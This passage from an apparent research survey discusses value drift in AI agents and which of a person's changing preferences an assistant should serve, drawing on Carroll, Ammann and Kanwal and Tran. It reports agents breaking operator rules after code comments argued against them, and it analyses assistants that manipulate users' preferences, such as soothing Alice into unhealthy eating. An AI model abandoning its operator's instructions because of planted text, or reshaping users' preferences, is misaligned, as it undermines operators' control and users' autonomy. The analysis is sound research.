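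Agents break one kind of rule more often than the other, which suggests that training had already given the models a concern for security or privacy. If long tasks simply made agents less likely to follow instructions, they should break both kinds about equally often. An agent's behavior can drift gradually in this way even if its values are fixed. Suppose an agent always gives its instruction a weight of 5.5 and each new security warning a weight of 1. It obeys through five warnings and disobeys from the sixth on.

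The comments may also have changed what the agents believed. One claimed that outside auditors had found a critical privacy problem and that the old practice was now forbidden. An agent that believed this could reasonably conclude that its operator no longer wanted the rule. In that case, only a derived preference changed. The danger is the same either way, because anyone who can edit the code could invent such a warning.

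Some violations probably had nothing to do with values. Even when no comments argued against a rule that favoured convenience, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it increasingly often. The check for deliberate violations did not confirm that these were deliberate, so Saebo and colleagues suspect that the agents were failing to follow the rule correctly.

### Fading prompts and lost instructions

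In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how long a model keeps an assigned value when nobody argues against it. At the start of a conversation, they told the model to act as someone who strongly valued or strongly rejected benevolence, meaning concern for the welfare of people close to them. They then asked it 100 questions without repeating the instruction. They ran each condition 50 times with Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B.

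Both instructions gradually lost their influence, and the answers moved towards neutral, slightly faster for models told to reject benevolence. This convergence fits a fading instruction better than a new value learned from the conversation, which would probably have moved both groups in the same direction. However, the test covers only one value, and a role that a model adopts for a conversation may fade faster than a task it has to complete.

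An instruction can also disappear altogether. Software for long-running agents often replaces a full context with a summary, a process called compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes compaction as one mechanism of goal drift. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent can't follow it, whatever it values. If this explains the drift, putting the rule back should restore the old behaviour, which is simple to test.

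### Stable individuals in a distorted society

Memory can carry changes in an agent's views from one conversation to the next. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) studied this in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, using about 1,200 simulated personas based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had an assigned position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which stress security, to self-expression values. The personas met in pairs to discuss topics such as the retirement age. After each discussion, a summary was added to each persona's memory, including any change in that persona's views.

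Another language model judged which values the personas expressed. By its stricter standard, the results were:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas that expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Personas whose values drifted later | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented, assigned → final | 10.3% → 18.4% | 10.3% → 37.2% | 10.3% → 39.2% |
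| Balanced on both scales, assigned → final | 19.8% → 13.0% | 19.8% → 7.7% | 19.8% → 6.6% |

The population changed a great deal although few individuals drifted. With Gemini, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 27 percentage points, but only 3.9 percent of personas drifted. Both can be true because Atif and colleagues measure drift from what a persona expressed in its first two conversations, not from the values they assigned to it. Most of the distortion must therefore have been present from the first conversations. The distortion went in the same direction with all three models, which suggests that the models' own tendencies overrode the assigned values.

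The drift figures may be somewhat too low because they compare a persona's first two conversations with its whole history, about six conversations on average. That history includes the first two, which partly hides later changes. But even if drift were several times larger, the failure at the start would still be the larger problem for GPT-4o and Gemini.

Atif and colleagues also ran 82 personas without details such as age, country and occupation. The share that expressed their assigned values at the start rose to 71 percent with GPT-4o and 68 percent with Gemini, but only 39 percent with Gemma. Later drift was slightly higher with all three models than it had been when the details were included. The demographic details apparently made it harder for the models to adopt the assigned values, but had little effect on whether the values lasted.

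### Judging an agent from one evaluation

GPT-5 mini would have passed a check on the first coding task, but it went on to break the same rule in every run. The newer trading agents looked reliable when they started with a clean record, but several failed after taking over from another agent. A test in one situation can therefore fail to show how a model with the same weights will behave in another. Averaging over many situations does not fully solve this, because the average may not match the agent's behavior in any of them, as with the commuter who switched from the train to the car.

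A single run can also mislead. *The Horizon Gap* describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of failure and rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear link to how full the context is. If they happened in one run in ten, a single run would miss them 90 percent of the time, and 20 runs would still miss them 12 percent of the time.

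When an agent's behaviour changes, an evaluator can look for the cause by changing one thing and repeating the test. If restating the instruction restores the old behaviour, the instruction had probably lost its influence. If the agent abandons a rule to protect security but never gives up security to follow the opposite rule, it probably valued security from the start. If the change disappears when the same model starts with an empty context and no memory, its trained dispositions haven't changed. If the change remains, and the model has had further training since the last test, its values may have changed.

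These comparisons are easiest before deployment. After that, a check at the end of a task may find a problem only once the agent has spent hours on the wrong goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* therefore trains a second agent to detect and correct drift while the first is still working.

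## Which of a person's changing preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues ask which preferences an AI assistant should serve when a person wants different things at different times. In their example, Alice has a health problem, so she asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her fast food.

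Sometimes the answer depends only on facts. If Alice's doctor has told her that the problem has cleared up, only a derived preference has changed, and ordering the food still fits the wish for health behind her first request. The case is harder if she has learnt nothing new but now cares less about her health.

### Four answers for Alice

The assistant could serve her present preferences, because she is the one who will eat the meal or go without it, and adults are entitled to change their minds. But her first instruction only matters if she later disagrees with it, and an assistant that always obeys the latest request would then ignore it. Such an assistant couldn't give her the kind of help people often ask of friends, such as hiding their cigarettes.

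Or the assistant could hold Alice to her earlier commitment. People often judge better before temptation arrives, and some bind themselves for that reason, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. However, a preference isn't better just because it came first. Alice may have made the request in a panic after reading a frightening article, and if she can never revoke it, the assistant will keep following it after she has calmed down.

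A third option is to go by her later judgement. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein have proposed this for nudges, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice. They consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Carroll and colleagues' continuation of Alice's story tests this idea. Her assistant learns in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that later approval can mislead if manipulation produced it. He suggests requiring the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

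Pettigrew's own theory of choice, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives some weight to past, present and future selves. Suppose Alice would score the assistant's options like this:

| Alice's preferences | Refuse | Order the food |
|---|---|---|
| When she made the request | 9 | 1 |
| Now | 2 | 8 |
| Next year | 7 | 4 |

If her past, present and future selves get equal weight, refusing averages 6 and ordering 4.3, so the assistant should refuse. If they get 10, 70 and 20 percent of the weight, ordering scores higher, at 6.5 to 3.7.

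The result depends on the weights, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose them. If Alice sets new weights at every decision, she may make plans that she later abandons. On Monday she might give most weight to her Monday self and plan to eat healthily on Friday, then give most weight to her Friday self when Friday comes and order the burger. Her scores may also already reflect how much she cares about her later selves, in which case weighting them would count that concern twice.

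An assistant can also change the selves whose scores it averages. Suppose soothing Alice would raise next year's score for ordering from 4 to 10. With equal weights, soothing her and ordering the food would then average 6.3, which beats the 6 for refusing. Combining one person's preferences over time is like combining many people's votes, except that here the assistant can change the voters.

### Parfit on time and Paul on transformation

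The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can evaluate her life from outside time, since she always does so at a particular moment. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared two theories of what a person has reason to do. Under the self-interest theory, she should do what is best for her over her whole life, while under the present-aim theory she should do what best serves the aims she has now.

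Under the self-interest theory, a person may favour herself over other people but may not favour tonight over next year. Parfit asked what justifies treating the two differently. If her reasons can depend on who she is, perhaps they can also depend on when she is choosing, as the present-aim theory holds. The main objection to that theory is that it can leave people with no reason to provide for needs they don't yet care about. A woman of 25 who is indifferent to her old age would have no reason to save for it, even if she were certain to want the money later. Parfit allowed for a version in which rationality requires some concerns, but its defenders have to explain which ones.

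Parfit also noticed that people want some desires fulfilled only if they still have them, and others even if they don't. Alice wants the burger only if she is still hungry when it arrives, but she made her request to refuse unhealthy food for times when she would no longer agree with it. Parfit's example of the poet, which Carroll and colleagues adapted for their story about Derek, suggests that this doesn't give the request more authority, though it may seem to. A young man wants to be a poet whatever he may want later, but by the time he is older he has lost the ambition. Few people think he must write poems for the sake of his younger self.

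L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns choices that change the chooser. Having a first child, for example, may teach a woman things she could not have learnt otherwise, and may also change what she cares about. Paul argues that she can't choose rationally by comparing how much she would value each life, because she doesn't know what life with a child would be like for her.

The main objection is that she can learn from other people. If 80 percent of parents like her are glad they had children, she can assign probabilities to being glad or sorry, much as the traveller did with sun and rain. Pettigrew defends an approach like this, though Paul isn't convinced. It deals better with her ignorance than with the change in her preferences, because parents judge their lives by preferences that parenthood helped to form. She can use the 80 percent to estimate how likely she is to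 be glad, but not to decide how much weight that gladness deserves today.

### A fixed or a moving target

The developers of an AI system face a similar choice. They can use static alignment, where the system aims at what people wanted when it was trained, or dynamic alignment, where it aims at what people want at any given time. If developers train a system to promote welfare and people later decide that animal welfare matters too, only a dynamically aligned system would then take animals into account.

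Static alignment makes a system harder to redirect, which could be useful if it has to warn people about buried nuclear waste for centuries. But it also imposes today's values on people who may have good reasons to reject them. Dynamic alignment avoids this, but the system has to keep finding out what people want, perhaps from their messages or movements, which leaves them with less privacy. Both kinds of system could also gain by influencing people, as with initial and real-time reward.

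The distinction doesn't settle Alice's case. A dynamic assistant follows what she wants now, but part of her may still want it to honour her earlier request.

### Six further objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can influence someone's preferences. Two of them are real-time reward, which can favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and initial reward, which can lock in whatever he wanted at the start. The other six recommend the following in four of their examples:

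| Objective | Bob, not yet a conspiracy theorist | Derek, who dreams of being a poet | News reader who still trusts the feed | Diana, tired on the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Show conspiracy theories | Push him into poetry, but stop at the last step | Ordinary news | Nudge her to exercise |
| Natural-shift reward | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Do nothing | Do nothing | Ordinary news | Do nothing |
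| Myopic reward | Do nothing | Push him into poetry | Clickbait | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen | Depends on the preferences chosen |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Do nothing | Do nothing | Ordinary news | Do nothing |

Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end. This is appealing because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it ignores all earlier objections, so the system has even more freedom to influence people than under real-time reward. Final reward favours influencing Bob even if the system plans only one step ahead. In Derek's case, the highest-scoring plan is to keep him in a life he hates until the last step and then let him return to his old ambition, because he will then rate all those years highly.

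The natural-shift objective scores the system by the preferences the person would have had at each step if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probability. People can then grow and change, and the system gains nothing by trying to change the preferences it is scored on. But the objective can fail, as it does for the news reader. Without clickbait he would have gone on trusting the feed, and a reader who trusts the feed prefers a clickbait article to an ordinary one. The system therefore shows him clickbait every time, even after the clickbait has disillusioned him. It also has no reason to help people develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

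Under the constrained objective, the system maximises real-time reward using only policies that leave the probability of every sequence of preferences the same as under inaction. This rules out all influence on preferences, including harmless side effects. A navigation app couldn't send a cyclist along the river if the ride might make her fond of it, even if every other route was slower. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the constraint leaves inaction as the system's only option.

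Myopic reward counts only the next step, scored by the person's preferences at that moment. A system that ignores the future has no incentive to change people's preferences for later reward, but it may still change them by accident, as with clickbait. If someone already believes in conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them more. It also can't carry out useful plans that make the person worse off at first, such as a fitness programme.

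With privileged reward, the designer picks one set of preferences and scores everything by it. This is fine if the designer picks well. One candidate is what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition. The philosopher Roderick Firth proposed judging by the reactions of an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything. Nobody can reach that state, so there is no such person to ask. Picking among preferences people actually have can also go badly, as it would if the designer picked Derek's ambition.

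Under Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD), a policy passes only if it scores at least as high as inaction, over the whole period, under every preference state the person could reach. From the policies that pass, the system picks one where no state's score can be raised without lowering another's. Scores from different states don't have to be comparable, because a gain under one state can't make up for a loss under another.

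Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion is trivial because inaction always satisfies it. This overstates the problem, because in Taylor's case inaction passes the veto but fails the efficiency test. But they are right that the criterion would often recommend inaction. Diana's assistant has to leave her on the sofa because the tired Diana has a veto, and every further state she could reach adds another veto.

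ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than his target, so an assistant can get him to two by making him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. Every possible Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy passes. But the anxiety makes him miserable, and he scores his days at −5 instead of −1. The veto doesn't prevent this because each possible Charlie holds his own level of anxiety fixed when comparing the two policies.

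### How much rests on the inaction baseline

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show this for those eight but don't prove that every possible objective fails. All eight add up or compare scores for separate steps. Some philosophers, including David Velleman, deny that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, and an objective based on the shape of a whole life might do better.

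The conclusion also depends partly on the baseline, meaning what counts as doing nothing. Under final, myopic and privileged reward, the baseline does not affect which actions are recommended, only whether they count as influence. Under natural-shift reward, constrained reward and ParetoUD, changing the baseline can change the recommended actions. Researchers who study how social media feeds amplify content have used chronological feeds, other recommenders, random posts and having no platform at all as baselines.

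Suppose a reader could become either a sports fan or a politics fan, and would score three options like this:

| | Personalised feed | Chronological feed | No platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a sports fan | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| As a politics fan | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The personalised feed passes the veto if inaction means having no platform, because both of the reader's possible selves prefer the feed to nothing. It fails if inaction means a chronological feed, because the sports fan prefers the chronological one.

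Alice's case has the same ambiguity. If inaction means that the assistant ignores her request for fast food, the earlier Alice gets what she asked for. If it means that Alice has no assistant and phones the restaurant herself, the later Alice gets what she wants. ParetoUD rules out anything worse than the baseline for either self, so the choice of baseline partly determines which self gets what she wants.

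A baseline can also be bad for the person. Someone with an addiction may get steadily worse if nobody intervenes, and Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline in such cases. For an educational system, they suggest comparing its influence with a human tutor's. This may be more sensible, but it requires a view about what good teaching does to people's preferences.

A rule that uses only the model's numbers will treat Bob and Diana the same way, whatever the baseline. Anyone who would protect Bob but nudge Diana therefore needs information that the model leaves out, such as how each change came about.

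### Judging how a preference changed

The researcher Nora Ammann starts from this kind of information. Her argument in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) has three premises:

- People's values can change.
- Some changes of value are legitimate and others are not.
- AI systems increasingly have the power to affect how values change.

She concludes that developers must prevent AI systems from causing illegitimate preference changes and from blocking legitimate ones. An assistant might meet the first requirement by never influencing anyone, but it fails the second if it locks in its user's present values.

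Legitimacy here depends on how a value changes, so two people can come to hold the same value even though only one of them got there legitimately. Suppose a man finds jazz dull but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because she has joined a cult that worships it and breaks down its members with drugs and psychological pressure. Ammann proposes that the main difference is self-determination. The man directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it at any point. A third person, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows him hundreds of videos, falls in between.

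Some good changes fail this test. A person may reasonably choose a change that she can't interrupt, just as crossing a rope bridge may be worthwhile even if it is dangerous to stop halfway. Alice's request is an example, because she used her freedom to limit her later freedom. Ammann accepts that the test would rule out some changes that people would have been glad of, but thinks that abandoning it risks much worse. She also treats the test as provisional, since parents and teachers shape children's values long before children can direct the process.

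In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors go further and argue that preferences are a poor target for a general-purpose assistant, because they change, conflict across contexts and rest on people's reasons and values. Expected utility theory doesn't help to choose among preferences, because it doesn't specify which ones are acceptable. They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For Alice's assistant, these would be the standards of a good assistant.

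A good human assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request, ask whether anything has changed, and order the food if she insists. This seems better than mechanically obeying either instruction. However, people disagree about how paternalistic an assistant should be, and that disagreement has to be settled before this standard can be applied to her case. The standard's advantage is that the people affected can debate the question beforehand, in general terms, so that no assistant has to resolve it alone when Alice asks for food.

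Kanwal and Tran call their approach constructive alignment, because they think interaction helps construct preferences instead of just revealing them. In their framework, a system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five constraints:

- **Inner coherence** limits the total conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
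- **Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back from the end of the period.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the system moves her preferences away from where a reference policy would have led.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that the system does not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** requires the system to keep more options open for her when it is less sure what she wants.

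They also distinguish the system's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames its options. Designers and institutions control the interaction, so responsibility for its influence doesn't rest only on what the algorithm has learnt.

The formula for bounded influence can miss some influence because it compares the person's average preferences under the system with her average preferences under the reference policy. Suppose a reader would stay politically neutral without a news app, but with it has an even chance of moving one point left or right. Her average position is zero in both cases, so the formula gives zero influence, although the app is certain to change her. The definition of influence in Carroll and colleagues' paper would capture this change because it compares all the probabilities.

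Kanwal and Tran don't specify the tolerances, distance measures or reference policy, and they describe the five constraints as one possible set. An assistant therefore can't yet use the framework to decide what to do about Alice.

### Can influence pass its own tests?

Reflective endorsement is the constraint most open to manipulation. Like final reward, it judges a period by the preferences the person ends up with, which the system may have shaped. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries would pass easily, because she looks back without regret. It would also do well on inner coherence, because it resolved the conflict she felt between her appetite and her health by removing her concern for her health.

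Kanwal and Tran could reply that a system has to satisfy all five constraints at once. If the assistant soothed Alice by telling her fast food was harmless, it would violate epistemic integrity. If it changed her quickly, it could exceed the limit on influence. But it might satisfy both constraints by saying nothing false and talking about her health a little less each week. Together, the constraints make manipulation harder but don't rule it out.

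Another reply is to also ask the person beforehand, as Pettigrew suggests. The assistant can't have shaped the view Alice held before she used it, and she would have objected then. But this lets people veto changes they would have been very glad of. The sixteen-year-old who would come to love the violin rates years of practice well below years without it, so she would refuse the lessons. The woman who joined a choir for the music and became devout might never have agreed in advance to become devout, although no one manipulated her and she has no regrets.

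Tests of the process have an advantage because later changes in Alice's preferences can't alter whether an assistant lied to her or made it hard for her to leave. But people may be poor judges of how they changed, as most users of the biased writing assistants were. An evaluator would therefore need records of what the system did, and couldn't rely on users' reports of whether they felt free.

Slow influence could also change what people regard as manipulation, so the standard for judging the process may itself change. The economist David George partly answers a similar worry about second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to want. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his argument, most changes affect only what people want, so people can still judge those changes by their second-order preferences. Someone who has come to crave an AI companion's company may still wish she didn't,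 and that wish gives her grounds to object. If the companion also persuades her that the craving is good for her, her second-order preference has changed too, and George's answer doesn't cover her case.
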